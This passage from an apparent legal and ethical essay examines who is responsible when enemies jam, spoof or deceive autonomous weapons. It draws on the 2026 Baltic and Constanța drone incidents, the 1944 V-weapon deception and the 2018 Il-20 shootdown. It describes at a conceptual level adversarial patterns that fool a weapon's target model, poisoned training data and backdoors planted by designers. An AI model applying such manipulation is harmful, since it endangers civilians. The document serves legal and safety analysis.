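| Reviewer | Decides whether the expected use would be lawful, given the interference to expect | Reviews the weapon again after significant changes |
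| Commander | Fits the place, hours and field of fire to the weapon's known weaknesses | Suspends its use when warning signs appear |
| Operator | Learns what the weapon can't do | Watches it, reports odd behaviour and stops it if necessary |

The ICRC says that users must understand the risk of tampering, including adversarial attack, and how the weapon may react to spoofing. Commanders can't be expected to follow the mathematics of a trained model, but they can understand a warning such as "printed patterns sometimes make this gun detect a rifle that isn't there", and can see why it matters on a road where people carry shopping.

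Someone has to warn the commander that an enemy could deceive the weapon. The designer of an autonomous gun may know that certain patterns can fool its model but not that the gun will stand beside a market. The commander knows about the market, but the test reports may cover only how well the gun performed when nobody was trying to deceive it. Each could then act reasonably on what they know and still expose shoppers to a risk that no competent person who knew both facts would have accepted. The fault then lies mainly with whoever decided what went into the reports, or with the ministry if nobody did. A commander who has no reason to doubt an incomplete report has a good excuse, but one who notices that it never mentions an enemy ought to ask why.

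## Diverted weapons in practice: the drones of 2026 and earlier cases

In 2026, Ukrainian drones heading for Russian oil ports on the Baltic Sea repeatedly came down in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. All three belong to NATO and support Ukraine, so Ukraine had no motive to attack them. Officials in the three countries mostly blame Russia for jamming or spoofing the drones' navigation signals. If they are right, Russia interfered with weapons that Ukraine had deployed, and the people in danger live in countries that aren't fighting.

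### The Baltic incidents

On 23 March, a drone crashed near a lake in southern Lithuania, probably after veering off course during an attack on the Russian oil terminal at Primorsk. Lithuanian radar did not detect it. Two days later, one drone crashed in a Latvian village and another hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, without interrupting the electricity supply. The three governments stressed Russia's responsibility as the aggressor, according to *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*, an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW.

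On 7 May, drones flew into Latvia from Russia, and at least one exploded at an oil depot in Rēzekne, about 40 km from the border. It damaged four empty storage tanks and left about 30 square metres smouldering. Latvia protested to Russia, even though the drones were Ukrainian. The incident also led to resignations in Latvia's own government. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Evika Siliņa, said the defence minister, Andris Sprūds, had lost her trust, and he resigned on 10 May. Siliņa resigned too after her coalition collapsed.

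A NATO jet shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia on 19 May. On 18 October, a drone crashed in northern Lithuania and damaged a moving car without harming the person inside (Daily Baltic, *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania*, 2026). At least four more drones strayed into Baltic airspace on the night before 11 November, and no injuries were reported that day (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026). An unidentified drone briefly entered Latvia on 27 November (Reuters, *Drone briefly violates Latvian airspace, Latvian armed forces say*, 2026).

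By early December, Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 different days, by Estonia's count. Six came down on its territory, including the one that the NATO jet destroyed. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) gives the defence minister's figures. As far as public reports show, the stray drones hadn't injured anyone in the Baltic states by then.

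### Apologies and payments

Ukraine has apologised several times without accepting fault. After the incident on 19 May, its foreign ministry spokesperson, Heorhii Tykhyi, apologised to Estonia and "all of our Baltic friends" for "unintended incidents", but added that Moscow was redirecting the drones on purpose (European Pravda, *Ukraine apologises over drone incidents in Estonia*, 2026). According to RBC-Ukraine, he also argued that Ukraine was exercising its right to self-defence and that Russia had no right to blame others for the consequences of its own war.

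Estonian officials told Kyiv they expected it to control its drones better, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026). In public, though, Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, called the stray drones an acceptable consequence of effective strikes on Russia, LRT's *Estoński minister* (2026) reports. Russia accused the Baltic states of letting Ukraine use their airspace, which they and Ukraine deny.

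Neither Ukraine nor Russia appears to have accepted legal liability or paid anyone. According to BB.LV's *The oil depot in Rezekne affected by drone strikes will not resume operations* (2026), the depot's owner called the damage minor and said its insurer would cover it, but decided not to reopen because it couldn't keep its staff safe.

Latvian law at first compensated people without insurance only if their own authorities had acted unlawfully or declared an emergency. Early in June, a minister argued that drone damage was essentially the same as flood damage and needed no special scheme, as BB.LV's *The Latvian Ministry of Finance is confident that drone attacks are like floods or strong winds* (2026) reports. Parliament nevertheless passed a law on 18 June that lets people and companies claim for property, crops and animals damaged in military incidents, including by foreign equipment,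 according to BB.LV's *Enemies burned the native house* (2026).

InternetUA's *У Литві готують механізм компенсацій за випадкові збитки через роботу ППО* (2026) describes a narrower scheme that Lithuania prepared. It covers damage that Lithuanian or allied forces cause when they lawfully use weapons, for example to shoot down a drone. As described, it would cover a car hit by debris from a shootdown, but apparently not the car that the drone hit in October.

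People can be blamed for drone damage, unlike a flood, because somebody launched the drone and somebody else may have steered it. The minister's comparison still makes some sense from the victim's point of view, because the owner of a damaged house needs money soon and can't wait for two armies at war to hand over their records.

### Deliberate redirection or lost navigation?

Three days after the Rēzekne strike, Ukraine's foreign minister said investigations had proved that Russia deliberately diverted the drones. Tykhyi told Reuters that Ukraine had intelligence to support this. The Atlantic Council's *How Russia exploits drone incursions in the Baltics* (2026) also argues that Moscow is deliberately creating the problem, to make people in the Baltic states wonder whether supporting Ukraine is bringing the war to them. That aim would give Russia a motive to divert drones, but Russia could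 exploit accidents in the same way.

Kohv, in *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, calls the claim that Russia systematically takes over drones and redirects them "likely exaggerated". Kohv thinks jamming and spoofing that only cause navigation errors better explain most cases.

The Estonian figures give Kohv some support. Ukraine used thousands of drones against targets in Russia near Estonia during the period. If that means at least 2,000, fewer than 2% entered Estonia, and most of those stayed for only minutes. An army that could steer drones wherever it liked would presumably have sent more of them into Estonia, though it could still have steered a few there.

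Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, also lists mistakes in setting the routes as a possible cause, in which case Russia might have had nothing to do with some of the incursions. Nobody has explained why a drone flew over Lithuania and Latvia on 11 November before entering Estonia. Ukraine said in May that Russia had diverted the drones, but in October it said only that Russia may have done so.

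Even proof of spoofing wouldn't show that Russia meant to send drones across a border. Suppose Russia protects a port with a transmitter that pushes every drone in range 30 km to the west. Some may cross a border, although the transmitter's crew only wanted them to miss the port. Investigators would also need to know why the crew chose that direction.

Ukraine's choice of routes is also disputed. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine deliberately flew its drones close to the Baltic border because Russia wouldn't want to fire towards NATO territory. Ukraine denied this and said it chose routes that minimised any threat to its allies. The shortest route from Ukraine to Russia's Baltic ports runs past Latvia and Estonia, so flying near the border doesn't by itself show that Ukraine was using NATO territory to protect its drones.

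Another possible explanation for the Rēzekne strike is that jamming forced the drone to rely on onboard AI, which then mistook the Latvian oil depot for a similar-looking Russian one. The international lawyers Michael Schmitt and Klaudia Klonowska discuss this possibility in Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures*. In that case, neither side would have chosen the depot. Such a mistake would explain how a lost drone hit an oil depot in a largely rural region, but so would deliberate steering or bad luck, and no public evidence shows that the drone carried such software.

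### Schmitt and Klonowska on Russia's responsibility

Lawyers usually analyze such cases under the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as customary law. Under them, a state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

The jamming or spoofing is easy to attribute to Russia, because the people who did it almost certainly belonged to its armed forces, and a state is responsible for what its armed forces do. Schmitt and Klonowska consider it legally irrelevant that the drones were Ukrainian. It is harder to determine whether Russia breached an obligation, because only some of the rules depend on intent. The table sets out Schmitt and Klonowska's conclusions.

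| Rule | If Russia meant to divert the drones | If the diversion was a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty over airspace | Breach | Breach |
| Neutrality | Breach | Breach, because Russia could foresee the diversion |
| Ban on the use of force | Breach where a drone did damage, and arguably elsewhere | Arguably no breach, unless Russia disregarded a risk it knew or should have known about |
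| Start of an armed conflict between Russia and the Baltic state | Yes, if Russia meant to cause harm and did | Probably not |

They argue that a state which causes a military drone to enter another country's airspace without permission violates that country's sovereignty, whether or not it intended or could foresee this. The electronic warfare need only have contributed materially to the incursion. Even if an AI system on the drone made the final error, this would not clear Russia.

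Neutrality law protects countries that stay out of a war. Russia can have broken this law only if it could have foreseen the diversion. In that case, one has to weigh its interest in protecting its ports against its neighbours' interest in being left alone. Schmitt and Klonowska call this a close case but decide it against Russia, partly because the crashes in March had shown Russian operators what might happen in May.

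Intent matters more for the ban on force. The UN Charter prohibits force "against" another state, and they read that word as implying a purpose. States haven't generally treated stray missiles or navigational errors as uses of force against the country affected. On their reading, though, disregard would be enough if Russia knew or should have known that its armed drones were likely to cross the border, and took no precautions and gave no warning. An armed conflict likewise requires a state to *resort* to force, so a pure accident doesn't start one.

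They don't think any of the incidents was grave enough to count as an "armed attack", which would let the Baltic states use force against Russia in self-defence. The United States doesn't distinguish between a use of force and an armed attack, so on its view the two strikes that damaged property would qualify. On either view, the Baltic states may shoot down the drones and respond to Russia's breaches with measures short of force.

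Schmitt and Klonowska also consider whether Russia has an excuse. Under Article 23, *force majeure* excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. It doesn't apply if the situation is due to the state's own conduct, alone or in combination with other factors. They say this rules it out for Russia, whose electronic warfare contributed to the incursions. More simply, Ukraine's attacks gave Russia a motive to jam the drones but didn't force it to, since it could also have tried to shoot them down.

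Russia can't plead self-defence either, because Ukraine is lawfully defending itself against Russia's invasion. It also can't plead necessity, which excuses a state that has no other way to avert a grave and imminent danger, because the invasion helped create the danger.

They call the breach of sovereignty "irrefutable", which seems too strong. They compare deliberate diversion with the unintended effects of Russian jamming or spoofing, but don't consider that Ukraine may have set the route wrong, which would clear Russia altogether. Their causal test is also very broad. Under it, a state that shot down an incoming missile over its own territory would seem to violate its neighbour's sovereignty if the debris fell across the border.

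### Could Ukraine be responsible too?

Schmitt and Klonowska examine only Russia's responsibility, but their reasoning about sovereignty also applies to Ukraine. Ukraine's armed forces launched the drones, and the launches materially contributed to the incursions. Under that reasoning, it doesn't matter that Ukraine meant no harm. Ukraine's right to self-defence justifies strikes on Russia, but the Commission's commentary on the articles doesn't settle what self-defence means for third countries.

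Ukraine would have a better claim to *force majeure* than Russia would. The commentary gives the example of bad weather driving a state's aircraft into another country, and a drone under electronic attack is in a similar position. Once the drone is off course, its operators may be unable to keep it out of Latvia.

Ukraine could have kept the drone out earlier, however, by choosing another route or not launching it. Those alternatives may have been difficult, but according to the commentary, *force majeure* doesn't cover obligations that have merely become harder to meet. So, as with the poisoned sentry gun, the answer depends on which of the deployer's acts is at issue. Ukraine had a choice when it launched the drone, but could do nothing by the time it crashed.

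The exception for a state's own conduct might also apply to Ukraine. According to the commentary, a state can still use the excuse if it contributed to the situation unwittingly and in good faith, and its contribution didn't make the event any less unforeseen. Ukraine could probably still use the excuse for the March flights. The excuse is weaker for the October flight, because by then drones were known to stray. It is weaker still if the Swedish source is right that Ukraine deliberately flew along the border for protection.

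Article 23 has another exception, for a state that has "assumed the risk" of the situation. According to the commentary, the state must accept the risk unequivocally, and towards those to whom it owes the obligation. Ukraine would have had to tell Latvia something like "we will answer for any drone that strays". Knowingly taking a risk by flying armed drones near a border through heavy jamming isn't enough, and neither is an apology afterwards.

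A state can consent to conduct in advance or give up a claim later, but it must do so clearly. Tsahkna called the stray drones an acceptable price in a newspaper interview, which is probably too loose a statement for Estonia to have done either. His remark does suggest that Estonia is unlikely to bring a claim, and no Baltic government appears to have demanded compensation from Ukraine.

If both states broke their obligations, both can be responsible. Under Article 47, when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured state may hold each of them responsible but can't recover more than its total loss. Russia and Ukraine weren't acting together, so they would have committed separate wrongs that contributed to the same damage. In that case, according to the commentary, each state answers for its own conduct.

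Each may still have to pay for all of the damage. In 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice didn't establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and failed to warn the ships. It ordered Albania to pay for all of the damage. By the same reasoning, if Ukraine knows that one of its drones is loose and could warn its neighbours, Russia's interference doesn't excuse a failure to warn them.

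### Sea drones at Constanța

The question of a warning came up a month after the Rēzekne strike, when an explosive Ukrainian sea drone blew up near an oil terminal in the Romanian port of Constanța on 5 June. Nobody was hurt. Ukraine said Russian jamming had made it lose control of the drone, and Romania's president blamed Russia.

Ukraine had lost control of four such drones. Ernst's *Explosion of Ukrainian naval drone in Romania's Constanța port triggers fresh tensions* (2026) reports that Ukraine told Romania about them only after port staff had found one. In Dawn's *Drone explodes in Romanian port; Ukraine blames Russia* (2026), the Romanian defence minister is reported as saying that Ukraine's warning allowed a timely evacuation. Both accounts could be true if the warning came after the discovery but before the explosion. The warning would then have helped, but Romania would have had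 good reason to want it sooner.

Ukraine may have caused the explosion. ACLED, which records armed conflict, reports in its *Ukraine war situation update* (2026) that the drone detonated either because it reached a preset deadline or because someone triggered it remotely. Russian jamming may explain why the drone was in the port, but not why it exploded there. If someone in Ukraine triggered it, the last human act before the damage was Ukrainian. A timer could safely destroy a lost drone in the open sea, where two of the others blew up, but it is dangerous if the drone has drifted into a harbour.

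In *Romania dispatch*, Coca-Constantinescu (2026) concludes that the law of armed conflict does not settle who is responsible when one side's interference sends the other side's weapon into a neutral country. But under the law of state responsibility, both states can be held responsible without a finding on which of them was the attacker.

A week before the Constanța explosion, a Russian drone from a large attack on Ukraine had struck a block of flats in the Romanian city of Galați and put two people in hospital. Romania held Russia fully responsible, while President Putin suggested that the drone might have been Ukrainian. This is the most harmful of these incidents, but neither government attributed it to jamming or spoofing, so it isn't clearly a case of diversion.

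### A Russian drone over Lithuania

In September, Ukraine seems to have diverted a Russian drone, reversing the two countries' earlier roles. NATO jets shot down the drone, a Gerbera carrying explosives, over central Lithuania on the night of 15 September. President Gitanas Nausėda said that, according to preliminary information, Russia had sent it to attack Ukraine and Ukrainian electronic warfare had thrown it off course (Meduza, *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course*, 2026).

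If Nausėda is right, and the rule on sovereignty takes no account of intent or foreseeability, Ukraine violated Lithuania's sovereignty by defending itself. Ukraine could plead necessity more plausibly than Russia, because it didn't create the danger by invading anyone. But that excuse also fails if the act seriously harms another state's essential interests, and Schmitt and Klonowska say that sending armed drones into a country's airspace plainly impairs its security. Ukraine would then have no excuse for the violation, even though it was saving its own people from the drone, and many would find that hard to accept.

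One could avoid this result by asking whether the defender took reasonable care, not only whether it helped cause the incursion. A defender that jammed a drone would then be at fault if it could have safely shot the drone down instead, or if it knew its signals regularly pushed drones over the border and did nothing about it. That standard would probably still count against Russia in May, but it could excuse a Ukrainian crew that had only seconds to stop a drone from reaching a city.

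The Baltic governments blamed Russia for jamming Ukrainian drones that came down on their territory, but when Ukraine did the jamming, Lithuania's president, Nausėda, treated it as an unfortunate accident and didn't criticise Ukraine in his reported remarks. The difference may be justified, since Russia started the war and so created the need for both sides' jamming. But it means official statements show more about whom a government supports than about how it thinks the law divides responsibility.

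### False reports about the V-weapons, 1944–45

In June 1944, Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at London. The V-1 was a small pilotless aircraft that held its course with a compass and gyroscopes. A propeller on its nose measured the distance flown, and the bomb dived after a preset distance. Nobody could redirect it after launch, so German crews improved their aim by finding out where earlier bombs had landed.

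The Germans asked their agents in Britain where the bombs were landing, not knowing that British intelligence controlled those agents. Most of the bombs were falling short of central London, in the south-eastern suburbs. In his memoir *Most Secret War* (1978), the British intelligence scientist R. V. Jones describes a way to stop the Germans from correcting this. The agents would report the true locations of bombs that had flown too far, but with the times of bombs that had fallen short. The Germans would match the times to their launch records, conclude that the short bombs had gone too far, and reduce the range. Jones knew that this would keep bombs falling around Dulwich, where his parents lived.

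Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defence, objected that the government had no right to decide that some Londoners should die in place of others. Accounts differ on how much the cabinet then approved, but the agents kept sending misleading reports and did much the same when V-2 rockets followed. J. C. Masterman, who chaired the committee supervising the double agents, writes in *The Double-Cross System* (1972) that the average point of impact moved east by about two miles a week for four weeks in early 1945, until it lay outside London. It is hard to know how much of this shift the reports caused.

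Germany was trying to kill Londoners anyway, so the British deception didn't turn a lawful attack into an unlawful one. Nobody would say it relieved Germany of responsibility for the deaths in Dulwich. Britain aimed to save lives by keeping the bombs away from the most crowded districts. Still, some of the people who died would probably have lived without the deception, and their families could fairly ask the British government to justify its choice, which is what Morrison was worried about. The enemy in the market example has no such justification, because its deception adds deaths.

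The method resembles data poisoning, except that people, rather than a machine, learned from the corrupted data. The Germans used reports of past results to adjust future attacks, and the British corrupted the reports. Jones also says that the Germans fitted some V-1s with radio transmitters, which showed that the bombs were falling short, but that the Germans trusted their agents more. Engineers recommend comparing two sources of information in autonomous weapons, but an army that does this can still believe the wrong one when they disagree.

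### A Russian aircraft off Syria, 2018

On 17 September 2018, Israeli jets attacked targets near the Syrian port of Latakia. Syrian air defences fired back with an S-200, a Soviet-designed missile that homes in on radar reflections. It hit an Il-20 reconnaissance aircraft belonging to Russia, Syria's ally, and killed all 15 people on board.

Russia's defence ministry blamed Israel. It said the Israeli pilots had used the Il-20 as cover, that the missile had locked on to the larger aircraft, and that Israel had given less than a minute's warning of the raid. President Putin was milder and described a chain of tragic accidental circumstances. Israel expressed sorrow for the deaths but held Syria responsible. It said its jets were already back in Israeli airspace when the Syrians fired, and that the Syrian crews hadn't checked whether Russian aircraft were in the air.

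If Russia's account is correct, Israel exploited the way the missile picks out a target, and at least risked the lives of the people on the Il-20. The Syrian crew would still share responsibility, because they chose to fire with a large friendly aircraft nearby. If Israel's account is correct, nobody deceived the Syrian crew, and the deaths resulted from a careless mistake.

A week later, Russia announced that it would send Syria newer S-300 missiles and command equipment to let Syrian crews identify Russian aircraft. This suggests that Russia, though it blamed Israel, also thought the missile's users had lacked a basic safeguard.

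### How close these cases come to the market example

In most of the 2026 cases, the drones probably lost their way, so these cases are closest to the version of the market example in which the enemy blinds the weapon. If Russia did steer some of the drones, those cases are closer to the version in which the enemy takes control of it. The 2026 cases are good evidence that an army should expect interference, that interference can endanger people far from the intended target, and that victims may get only an apology from the army that launched the weapon.

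These cases offer much less evidence about printed bags and poisoned data, because none of them shows an enemy deceiving a weapon's learned target recognition, or corrupting its training data, to make it kill civilians. The false reports of 1944 misled the people who set the range, and the Syrian missile followed radar reflections without any trained model. The Rēzekne strike would be the closest match if onboard AI chose the depot, but even then Russia would only have cut the drone off from its navigation signals, and the model would have made the mistake without being deceived.

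The precautions differ too. After March, Ukraine could reasonably have looked for routes further from the border, or fitted more drones with a way to navigate without satellites. It couldn't have relied on an instruction to crash on crossing into Estonia, because a spoofed drone may calculate that it is still over Russia. None of those measures would help with a sentry gun whose position is well known and whose model misclassifies a shopping bag as a rifle.

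## Whether blame is shared, added or lost

There may be a responsibility gap even when an enemy turns an autonomous weapon on civilians and so seems to be the culprit. The manipulation gives the deployer an excuse, and an enemy who only wanted to get past the weapon may have one too.

### The argument that some human can always answer

Those who deny that there is a responsibility gap give different reasons. The philosopher Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that military and civilian leaders share responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does because they set the limits within which it works, much as they do for soldiers. The philosopher Michael Robillard argued in 2018 that critics incoherently imagine a machine that makes real decisions but can't answer for them. If the machine isn't a genuine agent, he said, it only carries out what a group of people decided earlier, and we should treat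 what it does like any other case of collective action. The international lawyer Gaeta, in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (2024), regards even the most advanced weapon as a tool, so the person who uses it carries out the attack.

Their shared reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An autonomous weapon carries out processes that people set up, and never decides anything in the morally relevant sense.
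2. So people made every decision that led to the killing, including the decision to switch the weapon on.
3. Those people knew, or ought to have known, that the weapon might kill someone it shouldn't.
4. Whoever exposes others to such a risk must answer for the deaths that result.
5. So some human is always fairly answerable for a wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon.

Premise 4 is too strong. An ambulance driver also exposes pedestrians to a risk of death, but we don't blame a careful driver who hits someone running out from behind a van. The premise is more plausible if it covers only *unjustified* risks, but then the argument no longer applies to every death.

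Manipulation adds the enemy to the people whose decisions led to the killing. When hackers choose the victims, the conclusion is clearly true, since it requires only that some human be responsible. But this doesn't show that whoever switched on the weapon must answer for what it does, which is what most defenders of the argument want to show. Manipulation also weakens premise 3 for the deployer, who may have known that the weapon makes mistakes but had no reason to expect this one.

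### Four combinations and a hard case

The table shows who is to blame for the twelve deaths at the market, depending on whether the enemy is culpable for them and whether the deployer took reasonable care.

| | Careless deployer | Careful deployer |
|---|---|---|
| **Culpable enemy** | Both, as when hackers get in with the factory password | The enemy, as when its agents print a pattern that no reasonable test would have found |
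| **Enemy not culpable** | The deployer, as when fighters expect a dazzled gun to hold its fire and the deployer never tested whether it would | Apparently nobody |

One could always blame whichever side started the war, but that would settle every death in the war the same way.

For the hard case, suppose the deployer built the gun to stop firing whenever its cameras lose a clear view, and tested this with several kinds of laser. The fighters have seen the gun stop firing when dazzled, and they expect it to do so again. On market day, their laser reflects off a wet road. The image stays clear enough for the gun to keep firing, but the distortion makes the model classify umbrellas as rifles, which neither side had any reason to expect.

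This is a responsibility gap, rather than just an accident, only if someone ought to be answerable for the harm. When lightning kills a shopper, for example, nobody ought to be. Sparrow's reason for thinking someone should be answerable was that the killing would be a war crime if a soldier did it. Whether that reason applies here depends on the kind of mistake the gun made. A competent guard who can't see properly holds fire, and one who shoots blindly into a market has done something terrible. If the gun made that sort of mistake, there is a gap, because a guard who did the same would have been to blame. If a careful guard could have made the same mistake, the harm was an accident, because nobody would have been to blame with a guard there either.

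An army that knows its guns make mistakes a human guard wouldn't make has to justify using them. It might be able to if they kill far fewer people overall. It would then have given up the chance of finding a culprit in exchange for fewer victims, which most people in the town would probably accept. So it seems better to call the hard case an accident, at least for the purpose of blame.

The deployer may still owe the victims' families an explanation and compensation, because it chose to put the gun there. Reed argues in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* for a mechanism that can assign accountability for deaths caused by autonomous weapons. It could require someone to explain what happened even when nobody deserves punishment.

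### Heller and Bo on mistakes by people and machines

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer who advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), would also call many such deaths accidents. Heller (2023) argues that bias, emotion and physical limits distort soldiers' decisions so badly that autonomous weapons will one day comply with the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do. Heller doesn't deny that nobody will be held accountable for some deaths. But nobody commits a crime when a reliable missile malfunctions, or when a soldier attacks a vehicle they honestly believe is an enemy tank. Heller therefore thinks an accountability gap matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers.

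In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo replies that nobody has good statistics on soldiers' targeting mistakes, and that people and machines increasingly make mistakes together. She cites a report by +972 Magazine on Lavender, an Israeli system that proposes people as targets. One source said officers spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was male. It would be hard to say whether a mistaken strike was the officer's error or the machine's.

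Bo also denies that the existing gap is inevitable. It exists partly because lawmakers wrote the criminal law to address intended harm and because governments have shown little will to deal with unintended harm. In her view, calling such harm a "mistake" can hide failures of a whole system.

Heller (2025) insists in a rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, that the standard is relative. An army may use an autonomous weapon only where the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would, and the state must show that it does. Heller also asks why a dead civilian should care what kind of error caused the death. Bo's point about accountability is not among the rejoinder's five topics.

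That point matters because there are two ways to measure a gap. Suppose, with invented figures, that soldiers kill ten people by mistake in a year and someone answers for four of those deaths, while guns kill three by mistake and nobody answers for any. That leaves six deaths nobody answers for with soldiers and three with guns, so the guns are better by Heller's measure. But an army has little reason to make fewer mistakes if they never have consequences, which is closer to Bo's concern.

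Manipulation makes the comparison less stable. Suppose the enemy learns to fool the guns and causes six more deaths. If we count those deaths as answered for because the enemy is to blame, the guns still leave only three unanswered. If we count them as unanswered because nobody will catch the enemy, the guns leave nine, more than the soldiers. The number also changes with the enemy's tactics, so a state can't show once and for all that its guns do better.

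### A fixed sum of blame, or independent amounts

Blomberg and Zimmerman reject the common assumption that the enemy and the deployer must divide a fixed amount of blame. If each person's blame depends on what that person did, knew and intended, one person's blame does not affect the other's, and both can be fully to blame for the same death.

There is good reason to reject the idea that blame is a fixed sum divided among those responsible. Suppose a commander leaves the factory password on an autonomous gun, and a hacker uses the password to take control of the gun and kill shoppers. If blame were a fixed sum split equally, the commander would bear half of it. If forty hackers had worked on the attack together, the commander's share would fall to a forty-first, though the commander had done exactly the same thing.

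Assuming that blame is a fixed sum may also explain why the hard case looks like a gap in responsibility. If twelve deaths carry a set amount of blame and neither side can fairly take any, some blame seems to be left over that belongs to no one. Nothing is left over if each side's blame is independent of the other's, because both amounts can be zero.

We think better of a commander when we learn that an enemy engineered the deaths, which gives some support to the idea that blame is a fixed sum. But we may think better of the commander only because we had suspected something worse, or because we now see how little the commander could have foreseen, and neither reason requires the enemy to take over part of the blame.

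If one person's blame doesn't reduce another's, a court should sentence the hackers for murder without giving them a lighter sentence because the commander was careless. The commander should get whatever punishment that carelessness deserves, which is normally much less. Treating blame as a fixed sum to be divided is also dangerous inside an army. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how everyone involved in a strike can shift the blame. The person who estimated the casualties feels that the commander demanded an unrealistic figure, and the commander relied on what looked like good information. An enemy who interferes with the weapon gives them another particularly convenient person to blame.

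Compensation differs from blame because the families' loss is a fixed sum. Suppose a court assigns 75% of a €1.2 million loss to the enemy and 25% to a careless deployer. If each is liable only for its own share and the enemy never pays, the families get €300,000. If each is liable for the whole amount, the families can collect all €1.2 million from the deployer, which can then try to recover €900,000 from the enemy. The deployer would have a good claim to that money because, as Bazargan-Forward argues, the enemy wronged the careless deployer too. This second rule makes the deployer bear the risk that the enemy never pays, which seems fairer than leaving it with the families. It doesn't imply that the deployer is as much to blame as the enemy.

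### Why careless fielding is seldom a war crime

A prosecutor can usually show that the commander carried out an attack, but proving the commander's state of mind is difficult. Gaeta explains that the crime of attacking civilians requires an act, such as launching an attack, and a circumstance, which is that the target is civilian. The user of an autonomous weapon performs the act even if the weapon strikes civilians only because it failed.

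Additional Protocol I makes it a war crime to attack civilians "wilfully" if the attack causes death or serious injury. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness about whether the people attacked were civilians as sufficient. The ICC's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, refers to "intentionally" directing attacks against civilians, and the document that defines the court's crimes requires intent regarding both the attack and the civilian status of the people attacked. Lawyers still dispute whether knowingly taking a serious risk could be enough at the ICC.

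Negligence isn't enough to convict someone at either court. Bo's *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* contrasts this with cases involving self-driving cars, where national laws against negligent homicide can apply. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) notes that failing to take precautions in an attack isn't in itself a war crime.

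A commander who never considers whether the gun still has its factory password may have broken the law of armed conflict, but hasn't committed a war crime. A commander who knows the password is unchanged and that hackers are trying to get in, and switches the gun on anyway, is reckless. That might be enough for a conviction under the Yugoslavia tribunal's approach, but the ICC might acquit. The case against the commander is stronger if the gun has already shot people carrying printed bags and the commander uses it again without fixing the problem. Gaeta thinks that using a weapon that has produced such strikes before could show intent.

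The Rome Statute also covers attacks on military targets that cause excessive harm to civilians, at least in wars between states. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that the commander was aiming at civilians, but must show that the commander knew the harm would be excessive. A commander deceived about what the gun will do is unlikely to have known that.

The hackers, if caught, are much easier to convict because they meant to attack civilians. Under the Rome Statute, intentionally directing an attack against civilians is a crime even if nobody dies. So if handing out the bags counts as directing an attack, the enemy's agents committed the crime before the gun fired.

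Bo expects prosecutors to pay more attention to omissions, because people increasingly supervise weapons instead of aiming them. That would affect a commander who watches the gun shoot people carrying bags and leaves it on. Even if the enemy is wholly to blame for the first death, the commander could have switched the gun off before the fifth.

### Whether prosecutors can reach the designers

Courts tend to blame the person closest to the machine. After the Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, investigators found failings by both the safety driver and the company. Prosecutors charged the driver but dropped the case against Uber. Bo cites aviation research that found a similar pattern, with pilots remaining responsible even as automated systems took over more of the flying. The operator of a sentry gun could likewise get blame that belongs to people who never went near the market.

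To decide whether a programmer is criminally responsible, Bo would ask whether the programmer could foresee the risk and whether guarding against it was part of the programmer's job. For jamming, spoofing and adversarial inputs, she thinks the answer depends on how the enemy interfered, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether the programmer could have protected the weapon. She thinks programmers may not be responsible for communication failures caused by jamming, or for unforeseeable changes in the enemy's tactics. She also says that wrong labels in the training data may be someone else's fault. If the enemy poisoned the data, the enemy is at fault, though whoever left the training footage unprotected may share the fault.

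Gaeta doubts that programmers can commit war crimes through a weapon's failures, because they normally work in peacetime and a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict. This objection is weak for the sentry gun, since its engineers retrain it every month during a war. Bo makes a similar point about programmers who update a weapon's software during a conflict. But a programmer must also have the state of mind required for a war crime, and a careless programmer doesn't have it.

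A prosecutor might instead accuse the designer of helping someone else commit a war crime. Bo and colleagues explain that the designer would have to know about the conflict and know that the work would assist the crime. The Rome Statute also requires the designer to act for the purpose of facilitating it. When a weapon is manipulated, the main criminal is usually the enemy. The charge could therefore cover a designer who plants a backdoor on the enemy's behalf. It would rarely cover one who carelessly leaves a flaw in the model, because that designer helps the enemy without meaning to.

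Gaeta suggests that if the Article 36 duty to review new weapons bound individuals as well as states, a serious failure to carry it out might be a crime. The idea is untested, but it would apply to an official who approved the gun without asking whether an enemy could fool it.

### Whether the state answers in any event

Gaeta argues that a state is responsible for all unintended strikes in an attack that its forces launched, "whatever their cause". She thinks a weapon's high autonomy doesn't weaken the link between the state and the strike, because that link depends on whether the people who used the weapon were acting for the state, as soldiers are. She also thinks that a state can breach many of the rules, including the ban on attacking civilians, through an honest mistake.

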